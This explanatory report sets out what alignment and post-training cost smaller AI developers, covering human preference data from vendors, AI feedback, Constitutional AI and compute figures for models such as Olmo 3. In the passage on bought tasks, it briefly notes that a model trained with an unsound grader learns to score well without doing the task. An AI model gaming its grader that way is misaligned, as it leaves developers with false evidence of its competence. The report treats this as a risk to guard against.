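# What alignment methods cost smaller AI developers: human preference data, red-teaming and compute

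## What a developer pays for when it aligns a model

AI developers use "alignment" to mean getting a model to behave as they intend, for instance by answering a user's question or refusing to help with a crime. The first and longest part of a language model's training teaches it only to predict text. The model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the tokens so far, and it repeats this step to produce a whole passage, as Lambert explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). A model at this stage is called a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may produce five more questions, because both kinds of text follow questions on the web.

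Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, for both behaviour and skills. It requires human judgement, computing power, access to other companies' models and skilled staff time. The few largest companies can afford a great deal of each. A smaller developer, meaning any organisation that trains or adapts language models on a far smaller budget, has to choose among them.

### From base model to assistant

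In the textbook sequence that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), someone first writes good responses to a large set of prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types), and the developer trains the base model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The main expense can be paying writers, but often it is access to a stronger model, the teacher model, whose outputs serve as the examples. This is called distillation. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a project that assembled about 5.27 million examples, took maths and code answers from two outside models (Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), and had a teacher correct its own model's wrong attempts. Such answers can be very cheap. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that 500,000 examples for a small model would cost about $100 to replace at commercial rates.

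The developer next pays for comparisons, which are judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A collection of comparisons is called preference data. Developers often buy comparisons from vendors, companies that recruit and manage the people who do the judging. They can also use a model as the judge (a judge model), in which case the comparisons are called AI feedback. *The state of post-training in 2025*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, puts a human comparison at roughly $5 to $20 and AI feedback at under a cent. The Manning edition of Lambert's book lists operational complexity as a difficulty alongside cost, and adds that the answers being compared need to come from the model in training. This is called on-policy data, and a developer can't download it ready-made for a new model.

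Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the two main ways to train a model on comparisons. The developer first uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. The main model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the feedback comes from an AI instead of humans, the method is called RLAIF. With either kind of feedback, the developer pays for many chips, because the main model must keep writing new answers, and for engineers who can keep the training run stable.

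Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without the reward model or fresh answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) rates DPO about as hard to implement as SFT and lists as a drawback that the coverage and quality of the stored pairs limit the result. Developers short of chips can also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model fixed and trains only a small set of added weights.

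Before release, the developer tests its model through red-teaming and evaluation. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, so that the developer can find and fix its faults. It mostly requires skilled people's time, plus access to another model if that model writes the attacks. Evaluation is more routine, and involves running fixed sets of test questions again after each stage of training. A single run can cost very little, but repeated runs can become expensive. The small project behind *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) paid about $3 to have a commercial model judge 1,871 test items. Computing costs are usually reported in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip. Evaluation took about an eighth of the roughly 3,400 GPU-hours used for *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026), an academic project.

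Spending continues after release. A developer may run a safety classifier, a separate model that screens users' messages or the deployed model's replies. The developer then needs staff to review the cases it flags.

### Skills and behaviour on the same bill

What a company spends on post-training is usually a poor measure of what alignment costs, because much of post-training now goes into skills. According to Interconnects, GLM-5, a February 2026 model, went through SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning and then on agentic tasks (those in which a model works through many steps on its own), before a general stage. The reinforcement learning in *Turing LLM Post-Training* used about 76,000 prompts. About 16,000 of them trained the model to follow instructions, and the rest were maths, code and agentic work.

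The best measurements come from Olmo 3, a model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the compute used at each stage. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and comes in two versions: Instruct, an ordinary assistant, and Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers.

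| Stage of Olmo 3 32B, final runs only | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Base model | 1,102,842 |
| SFT on reasoning examples (both versions) | 18,070 |
| Instruct: SFT | 647 |
| Instruct: DPO | 775 |
| Instruct: reinforcement learning | 5,706 |
| Think: DPO | 661 |
| Think: reinforcement learning | 95,900 |

Reinforcement learning for Think took well over a hundred times as much compute as either DPO run, and its main purpose was better reasoning. Even the modest figure for Instruct includes training on maths and coding problems, which make up 84,000 of the 171,950 prompts that *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists for that stage. Alignment and capability training overlap. A model that follows instructions precisely is both more capable and better behaved, and the same SFT run can teach it to solve equations and to decline a dangerous request. Still, a published post-training total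 overstates the cost of alignment alone, perhaps by a lot.

Published compute figures can also be too low because they leave things out. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports GPU-hours only for the training that led to the released model, and expressly excludes tests, discarded runs and retries. Morrison and colleagues included such development work in their figures for Olmo 3, where it made up 82% of all compute outside data generation and 97% of the compute for DPO. The team used about 34 GPU-hours on trials for each GPU-hour in a final DPO run. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, warns that comparisons of training compute also leave out human labour.

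Totals that include staff and data are much higher than the cost of compute alone. Interconnects guesses $10–20 million for Meta's Llama 2, more than $50 million for Llama 3.1, which had a post-training team of about 200, and over $1 million for Tülu 3, an Ai2 project that bought no human data. These are one well-placed researcher's estimates, not figures from the developers' accounts. Still, even $1 million is far more than the roughly $14,000 that the Instruct-only stages in the table would cost at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate that Ettinger and colleagues use. Staff and experiments account for most of the difference.

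### How the costs behave

Some alignment costs recur, while others are mostly one-time. A developer pays to develop its training recipe roughly once. Ettinger and colleagues worked theirs out on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion one. A smaller developer that copies a published recipe may avoid much of the search, but not all of it, because settings that suit one base model need not suit another. At the SFT stage, the Olmo team still tried four learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the model, and ran each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Comparison data is a repeated cost because old answers resemble the model's current ones less and less as it changes, so a team that wants on-policy data (answers from the current model) has to collect again. Red-teaming and evaluation also recur with every release.

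Some costs also depend on the size of the model. Having a person compare two answers of a given length costs the same whether the model is large or small. Training compute per token rises in proportion to the number of parameters, by the standard rule used in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*. In practice it can rise a little more slowly. DPO for Olmo 3 Instruct took 225 GPU-hours at 7 billion parameters and 775 at 32 billion. Human labour is therefore a larger share of the cost of aligning a small model. A large model also needs many chips at once. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a university project, needed only 14 GPU-hours for preference training of its 8-billion-parameter model. Its larger model needed 32 chips, which the group got on a day when the shared cluster happened to be unusually free.

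Other costs depend on the number of users. A safety classifier that screens every request costs more to run as traffic grows, even if nobody trains the model again. Training choices also affect these costs. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which makes each answer more expensive to produce. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Both can be true, but a company with many users and thin margins would notice the more expensive answers before it benefited from the falling cost of capability.

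Money alone does not remove every obstacle. A vendor may turn away a small order. The licence or terms of service of a strong model may forbid customers to train a competitor on its outputs. Interconnects reports that researchers had largely stopped worrying about this by the start of 2025, but a company with customers and investors has more to lose than a research group. Sometimes what a developer needs is not available. The developer of Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size when Olmo 3 came out, has released no base model for it, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, so nobody outside can redo its post-training from the beginning. Ettinger's team also wanted a varied pool of reasoning models to generate answers for comparison, but found that few models showed their reasoning openly, so it used a strong model and a weak one from the same family.

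### When a cost becomes a barrier

How much of a barrier a cost is depends on its share of a developer's whole budget, so the same bill can be trivial for one organisation and prohibitive for another. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of Olmo 3 32B, from the start of training to the evaluation of the first Think version, at $2.75 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. The Olmo bill is less than 0.1 per cent of that spending alone, but it would take up many years of funding for most university departments.

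University and non-profit groups vary enormously in how much compute they use. At the low end, *Retell, Reward, Repeat* used a single chip, with training runs of between half an hour and four hours. At the high end are Ai2 and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus, whose 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million GPU-hours according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. Much of these groups' compute is allocated to them rather than bought. Ai2, for example, generated training data for Olmo 3 on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. The groups still need cash for human preference comparisons, because public compute allocations don't include annotators.

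A start-up that adapts an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, avoids the largest item in the table above. Singapore's publicly funded SEA-LION programme gives an idea of the scale. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 1,350 GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter version, including further training on some 200 billion tokens of text. A start-up doing similar work may well spend more on salaries for the two or three people who understand post-training than on renting chips.

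Mid-sized companies that train their own models are closer to the largest developers than to either of these. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu use figures of $141 million and $216 million for their research and development compute over four quarters, and estimate that final training runs took only 23% and 12% of those amounts. Either company could easily afford a million-dollar post-training project, but could not match a rival that runs dozens of them.

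A single hypothetical case makes it easier to compare prices across such different organisations. An invented company of 30 people spends $10 million a year, salaries included. It has downloaded an open-weight base model of 32 billion parameters and wants to turn it into an assistant using 100,000 comparisons. The budget is a round number, but the other details are realistic. Olmo 3 has a base model of exactly this size, so measured GPU-hours are available. *CantoneseLLM v2* used between 12,000 and 15,000 comparisons for each of its models, and Llama 2 used about 1.4 million, so 100,000 is well above a university project and far below Meta. Training a model like Olmo 3 from scratch would take more than a quarter of the company's annual budget. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final DPO run for Olmo 3 Instruct would have cost it $1,550.

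## Buying human preference data from vendors

If people judge the 100,000 comparisons for the invented company's DPO run, the judging will cost far more than the run itself, and the company will have to manage the purchase while it trains the model. Buyers rarely describe such purchases in public. The most detailed account is *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF. Much of it draws on a purchase he and colleagues made at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets.

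### How a purchase runs

The buyer first needs a vendor that will take the order. Vendors can organise only so many skilled people at a time, so they can pick their customers, and Lambert compares getting access to them to getting the newest Nvidia chips. They favour buyers who have large budgets, whose names look good on a customer list, or who may spend much more later. A newcomer with neither money nor reputation may have to wait or go to a younger vendor. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, Lambert's earlier account of the trade, suggests that new vendors win their first revenue from customers whom Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, has turned away.

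Default contract terms often prohibit the buyer from openly releasing what it makes with the data, which is awkward for a university group whose purpose is to publish. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Such threats are more effective from a company with lawyers and a large account.

The buyer and vendor then agree on written instructions for the annotators, which must turn the developer's idea of good behaviour into rules a stranger can apply. The developer must decide, for example, whether a cautious refusal beats a helpful answer with a small error. The instructions are long and cover many awkward cases. One of the few sets that outsiders have seen is OpenAI's for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes it as pages of guidance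 on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Even with good instructions, annotators can give too much weight to an answer's opening words, length or flattery, and the model learns these preferences along with the intended ones.

Demand for mathematics and code data is high, so buyers must book weeks ahead and can't easily move the slot if their model is late. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, about $500,000 buys six weeks of data in weekly batches. The first weeks are for calibration. The buyer reviews each batch, finds where annotators misread the instructions or the instructions were wrong, and sends corrections. It should expect to throw away a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By week four or five, the data should visibly improve the model.

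A buyer can only tell whether the data helps by training on each batch soon after it arrives and measuring the result, so the training code and tests have to be ready before the first delivery. The Hugging Face team was trying this for the first time. According to Interconnects, it saw no meaningful gains on its tests and spent the last weeks collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in. Hugging Face was probably better prepared than most start-ups would be. Lambert considers some waste normal even for experienced buyers, and thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

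The buyer also has to check that the judgements are human. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals for AI work, makes its contractors install time-tracking software partly for this reason, and has caught some of them using AI to critique the AI. If a developer pays $5 for one of these AI-written judgements, it has overpaid, because it could have got one directly from a chatbot for under a cent.

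Much of the hurry comes from the need for on-policy data, which means comparisons between answers like those the model in training would produce. These comparisons are the most useful because models differ in their wording and their mistakes. If a model pads its answers and annotators keep picking the tighter answer from each pair, the model learns to stop padding. Pairs from another model that never pads would not teach it this. Once training has fixed the padding, the old pairs no longer resemble the answers the model gives, and it may have new faults that no annotator has seen. The buyer must therefore keep its own model running for the annotators throughout the contract.

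This happens gradually. In preference training, people use "on-policy" loosely, and Lambert counts data from a closely related model as good enough. He also concedes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented". Some of the evidence comes from Ai2, whose researchers replaced a popular public dataset with comparisons of their own models' answers and gained a few per cent. Answers that people write for supervised fine-tuning don't have this problem, because the developer uses them to train a base model and they don't need to match an earlier assistant. A developer can therefore buy written answers at its own pace and reuse them, while comparisons tend to become less useful as its models change.

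### What 100,000 comparisons cost

In his book, Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at $1 to more than $10, somewhat below the $5 to $20 in his newsletter. At $1 to $10 each, the company's 100,000 comparisons would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, or 1 to 10 per cent of its yearly budget. The $500,000 contract in Lambert's example would cover all of them at $5 each.

The company also pays for management and for data it can't use. Suppose each comparison costs $5 and the company has to discard a fifth of what it receives. To end up with 100,000 usable comparisons, it must order 125,000, for $625,000. Suppose also that two employees spend three months on the instructions, the checks and the trial training. At about $333,000 a year per employee, all costs included, their time adds roughly $167,000. The total is close to $800,000, and the company must spend much of it again when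 it moves to a new base model.

The price depends mostly on who does the judging and how long they take. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article in the Swedish business press, collects pay rates from Mercor's pages. AI trainers across the industry earn an average of $31 an hour, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Mercor offers lawyers $60 to $150 and doctors $110 to $250. Some individual offers are higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. USC Viterbi's *Handshake Opportunity*, a notice to university staff, lists $160 to $185 for senior academics who judge how well a model understands their own papers.

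Such figures are offers, often preceded by "up to", and they vary widely even within one profession. Outlier, a platform that works with Scale AI, advertises up to $250 an hour to radiologists on its recruitment page, but Outlier AI's January listing, *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026), offered up to $120. At the low end of the market, actual pay can be far below the offer. Dagens PS cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle on a company that promised Swedish-speaking labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn reported rates as low as €3.

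The buyer pays more than the annotator earns. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, says contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of what Mercor bills. If they receive two-thirds, the customer pays 1.5 times the annotator's hourly pay, so a comparison costs hourly pay × 1.5 × minutes taken ÷ 60. The table applies this formula to the company's order, using the $31 average for a generalist and the midpoints of Mercor's ranges for lawyers and doctors. It assumes one person judges each pair and nobody checks the work.

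| Annotator and hourly pay | 3 minutes per comparison | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, $31 | $230,000 | $775,000 | $2.3 million |
| Lawyer, $105 | $790,000 | $2.6 million | $7.9 million |
| Doctor, $180 | $1.35 million | $4.5 million | $13.5 million |

An annotator needs about three minutes to read two 300-word answers with some care. Ten or thirty minutes is more realistic if the annotator has to check a legal citation or a drug dose. Lambert's range fits the generalist's row up to about thirteen minutes a comparison, but his lower end looks optimistic for anyone paying ordinary rates. At $31 an hour plus the vendor's share, a dollar pays for 77 seconds of work, so a buyer can get a comparison for a dollar only from people who earn much less or read very fast.

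Few developers need doctors for everything. If the company sent 5,000 of its comparisons to doctors at ten minutes each and the other 95,000 to generalists at three minutes each, it would pay about $225,000 for the first group and $221,000 for the second. The doctors would account for about half the bill while judging only 5% of the comparisons. Choosing which questions need an expert is therefore one of the most valuable decisions in the purchase, and the developer has to make it before seeing any data.

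Even if the company could afford to hire annotators directly, it could hardly recruit and supervise enough of them. At ten minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take about 16,700 hours. Contractors who work ten hours a week, the commitment in the Handshake notice, would each put in 60 hours over a six-week contract, so the work would require nearly 280 of them. The company has 30 employees. A good part of the vendor's share pays for finding, training and supervising the annotators.

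### From comparisons to expert-written tasks

The best-known purchase of human preference data is Meta's for Llama 2 in 2023. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 stages, updating the model along the way so that annotators judged recent answers. Each stage averaged about 100,000 comparisons, as many as the invented company's whole order. At Lambert's $1 to $10 per comparison, Meta's data would have cost between $1.4 million and $14 million.

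Large developers have since changed what they buy. Human-written answers lost their value first. By the time of Llama 3.1, in 2024, the best models wrote more reliable answers than hired writers on all but the most niche topics, according to Interconnects. Thomas Scialom, one of Meta's post-training leads, said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF instead. Models then also took over some of the work of comparing answers. Nobody outside the large companies knows how they now divide the work between people and models.

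Developers have also moved human effort towards work that models still do badly. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the people who do this work, explains why. Ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still not reliable enough for much professional use. Models did better at programming because a computer can check whether code runs, which lets them learn by trial and error. There is no such automatic test for a financial analysis or an advertising text, so AI companies began paying professionals to write tests for this kind of work.

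Such a test is usually a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model can apply to an answer one by one. A copywriter, called Katya in the feature, joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then the detailed criteria that made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed it. The project stopped two days after Katya started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Her next offer was closer to older preference work, grading real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions, so vendors still sell judgements of behaviour alongside the newer products.

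Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, got information on prices from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task consists of a prompt and a grader, which may be a rubric, a set of software tests or a comparison with a known answer. Many tasks also need an environment, such as an imitation of a spreadsheet program in which the model can click and type. Several interviewees said tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each and, in rare cases, $20,000. Katya's work would be near the bottom of the usual range. The advert that drew her in promised at least $45 an hour. At that rate, a four-hour task would pay $180 and cost the customer about $270.

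One interviewee had seen contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, and another said that contracts worth seven figures a quarter were common. A convincing copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000 before any tasks are written for it, although simpler website copies cost about $20,000. Two founders independently said that customers pay roughly four to five times as much for exclusive rights to tasks.

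A smaller developer seldom needs exclusivity, since it isn't trying to stay ahead of the few companies that would buy the same tasks. It could buy between 250 and 2,500 tasks for $500,000, the price of Lambert's comparison contract. The tasks must suit its model, which learns nothing from those it always fails or always solves because every attempt gets the same score. Interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. A task built to challenge the best model at one of the largest companies could easily be too hard for a 32-billion-parameter model to learn from. The grader must be sound too, or the model will learn to score well without doing the task. Builders check for this over many rounds, and a small team that buys ready-made tasks depends on those checks.

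Most of these tasks train skills, so a company that only wants its assistant to be polite, honest and careful does not need them. But a rubric can describe careful behaviour as easily as good accounting. A rubric costs $200 or more, at least twenty times as much as a $10 comparison, but unlike a comparison it can grade any number of new answers from any model, so it goes out of date more slowly. A few hundred well-made rubrics may be the better purchase for a developer that expects to retrain often, though nobody has published a study testing the two directly at equal cost.

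### The vendor market in 2026

The market has grown quickly. Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents cited in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 per cent of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the top customers. The growth seems to have continued. Sacra, a research firm for investors, estimates that Mercor was taking in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October. Its competitor Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue, according to Dagens PS.

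All other customers together therefore accounted for about $55 million of Mercor's half-year revenue. An order of $500,000 would have been less than 0.1% of the company's total revenue for the period. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but if it's even roughly true, a vendor has little reason to move its best people from a customer that spends tens of millions to one that might never come back.

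*The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At Mercor's stated average of $111 an hour, the average contractor works little more than an hour a day, so the headcount makes the workforce look much larger than it is.

Smaller buyers may find it easier to hire vendors in future. Mercor expects AI start-ups and large ordinary companies to bring in more revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a fuller Chinese summary of The Information's report. Mercor is giving investors this forecast while raising money from them, so it may be optimistic. But the company has a reason to seek other customers, because relying on a few is risky. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely after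 a security breach there in March. When Mercor announced $750 million of new funding in November, Foody wrote that it was bringing its training and evaluation services to businesses across the economy (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026).

Lower prices look less likely. Most of what a customer pays goes to the contractors, and an hour of a lawyer's time, unlike software, generally doesn't get cheaper as vendors grow. 茄子 gives Mercor's gross margin as about 27 per cent last year and 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. If Mercor gave up that whole 33 per cent, a $10 comparison would still cost almost $7. The company instead plans to raise its margin to 46 per cent next year.

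### Whether human data costs more than compute

According to one widely quoted estimate, human data is the largest expense in training the best models. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total 2024 revenue of major vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total cost of the compute used to train leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The vendors' revenue was about 3.1 times the compute cost.

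The two totals don't cover the same things. A vendor's revenue includes everything customers bought that year, including test questions, data they threw away and data for models that never came out. Some of the revenue had nothing to do with language models, since Scale AI also had a subsidiary for labelling images. Google buys from Surge AI, but Zhu and Kang don't name any Google models, so the vendor total may well include Google's purchases while the compute total leaves out its compute. The vendor total also misses some human data, notably the work of annotators whom developers employ themselves, as Google already did.

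The compute total is much narrower. Zhu and Kang state in their footnotes that it covers only the final training run of each model, which leaves out earlier research and data centre construction. Those omitted costs are larger than the cost of the final runs. OpenAI alone spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, by the estimate in the previous section, while Scale AI's revenue from all its customers was about $870 million. Comparing all data purchases with all research compute would almost certainly reverse the result. Interconnects took the opposite view to Zhu and Kang for this reason, calling human data cheap next to what large developers spend on chips.

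Zhu and Kang's figure for growth is even weaker. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and say that Mercor, which had started from almost nothing, drove most of the increase. The market as a whole can't have grown that much. If Scale AI took in $870 million in 2024 and the total had grown 88-fold, all vendors together would have taken in perhaps $10–20 million in 2023, about what Lambert guesses Meta spent on post-training Llama 2 alone.

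Two case studies support the estimate, and both assume a price of $100 for each expert example. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples in reinforcement learning that cost about $500,000 in compute. At $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. For SkyRL-SQL, a small model that turns questions into database queries, 600 examples would have cost $60,000, compared with $360 for compute. No one reported paying either amount for the data. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than compute if their assumed price were ten times too high. That is correct, but the $14 million is what MiniMax would have paid people to produce the examples, and a developer that gets its examples from another model avoids most of that cost.

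For a smaller developer, though, the narrow comparison is often the useful one. The invented company only wants to train its model once or twice, and doesn't have to pay for years of research or build data centres. If it buys 100,000 human comparisons for $100,000 to $1 million, they cost between 65 and 645 times as much as the $1,550 final DPO run. If it also needed as many trial runs for each final run as the Olmo 3 team did, its compute bill would rise to about $54,000, and the data would cost roughly 2 to 18 times as much. Human data is therefore probably the largest expense for a small developer that chooses to buy it, although it is a modest one for the richest developers.

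### Why Ai2 bought none

Ai2 is far better equipped than the invented company, but it still decided against human preference data for Tülu 3, its 2024 post-training project. Lambert, one of the project's leaders, said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, that the closed companies use people to judge preferences, and added, "We do not have the money." Ai2 used a judge model instead. He guessed that this cost over $50,000 and that the same work by people "would be millions".

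His guess is consistent with the prices above. The preference stage used about 200,000 prompts, so one comparison per prompt at $5 to $20 each would have cost $1 million to $4 million. Ai2 also trained models of different sizes and had a team member produce fresh comparisons for them as they changed, so one set of comparisons would not have been enough. At $1 per comparison, the bottom of Lambert's price range, each set could have cost about $200,000, but $1 is a poor price to plan on for a model that has to match Meta's in mathematics and in following precise instructions.

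Ai2 could not find a few million dollars for preference data, although Lambert said in the same interview that the work had the use of a few thousand advanced chips and that the $50,000 was trivial by comparison. He also spoke of projects with assets of more than $10 million. An institute that has already paid for its chips can run another experiment on them at little extra cost, but it needs new money each time it pays annotators. Ai2 also gets most of its funding from the estate of one donor, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and has no product whose sales would grow if users liked the model a little better.

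Time was probably also a reason, although Lambert cited only money. The project took about four months, during which 10 to 15 people trained roughly a thousand models. A six-week delivery would have taken up more than a third of that time. The team also settled its supervised fine-tuning only about a month before the end, so annotators would have spent most of the contract comparing answers from models that Ai2 was about to replace.

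## Replacing human comparisons with AI feedback

Ai2 got its comparisons for Tülu 3 from a judge model, and almost any developer can now do the same. They need a model that can reliably pick the better of two answers and a program that sends it the pairs. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that GPT-4 and similar models were the first that could do this reliably, since Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 had been too unreliable to supervise training data. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, but reports that the largest companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, despite the low price of AI feedback.

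### From two answers to a training example

The developer collects prompts and has a model, ideally the one in training, write two answers to each. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The developer then shows the judge model the prompt and both answers and asks which is better. In the Google study *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) numbered the answers 1 and 2 and read off the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as its next token. If these were 0.6 and 0.4, the pair went into the training data as a 60% preference for the first answer, which carries more information than a bare choice. Having the judge write out its reasoning first consistently brought its choices closer to people's. Detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks.

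Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its place in the pair, so Lee's team ran every comparison twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If a judge gives an answer 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.6. Other developers sample many judgements with the answers in random order and take a majority vote. In both cases, developers then train on the labels as they would on human ones, by DPO or through a reward model.

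Lee and colleagues also tried a version without stored comparisons. During reinforcement learning, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. Because the judge always rates answers from the current model, its feedback can't go out of date. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained the usual way with a judge of the same size 60% of the time. However, the judge has to run throughout training.

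### Written principles

A judge asked only "which is better?" applies the standards it learned in training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed how a developer can supply the standards instead. The team at Anthropic wrote about ten principles in ordinary language, called them a constitution, and used them in two stages.

In the first stage, the team took a model it had already trained to be helpful, which would therefore also help with harmful requests, and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had designed to elicit such help. When one prompt asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model named an app. The team then had the model criticise its answer under one of the principles and rewrite it. The model cited the neighbour's privacy and the law, and its new answer advised against the idea. After several such rounds, each with a randomly drawn principle, the team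 fine-tuned a base model on the final answers.

In the second stage, this fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge chose the one that better satisfied a principle. The team mixed these comparisons with human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as usual. People still supplied the harmful prompts and all the labels about helpfulness, but no labels about harm.

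The main benefit of AI feedback for a small team is that it can change the intended behaviour quickly. The team rewrites a sentence in the judge's instructions and runs the judge again, whereas a buyer of human data would have to brief the annotators again and pay for new batches. AI can also write rubrics. Vendors charge $200 or more for a task with a rubric, but Lambert describes instructions that have a strong model write 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each question. These rubrics cost far less, but a judge with the same blind spots as the model that wrote them will not detect what the criteria leave out.

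Lee and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of human and AI labels, using existing sets of human comparisons and replacing only the labels. People preferred the model trained on AI feedback to its SFT starting point 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. The figures for human feedback were 73% and 64%, and neither difference from AI feedback was statistically significant. When the AI labeler was no larger than the model being trained, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. But they used equal numbers of each, and a developer with a fixed budget could buy far more AI labels.

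### The same money spent on people and on models

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead held the budget fixed. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. They used SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the pairs, both with LoRA.

For the AI comparisons, a small open-weight model wrote the prompts and both answers, and a larger one, Qwen 3 32B, judged each pair 32 times in random order. The majority vote became the label. The human comparisons came from published datasets, which the team priced at $1.30 per comparison. AI feedback cost $0.0102 per comparison for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, so the same money bought far more AI comparisons than human ones.

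| Budget | Human comparisons | AI comparisons, helpfulness | AI comparisons, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,150 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Another judge model compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts against reference answers. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge rated the trained model's answer higher.

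AI feedback produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level as the share of its answers that broke off in mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest tracking that share as a cheap warning sign, since measuring it needs no judge. They think data quality limited the improvement, because one small model wrote every example and one judge labelled them all.

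Training on $1,000 worth or less of HelpSteer3, the best human dataset for helpfulness, hardly changed the models' performance. With $13,000 worth, Llama and Qwen did better than with the best AI feedback, but Olmo did not. On summarisation, AI feedback gave better results throughout. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with it and 59% with $13,000 worth of human data. Small human datasets even made performance worse. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before any training to 20% after training on 230 human examples, and it needed about 6,000 examples to recover.

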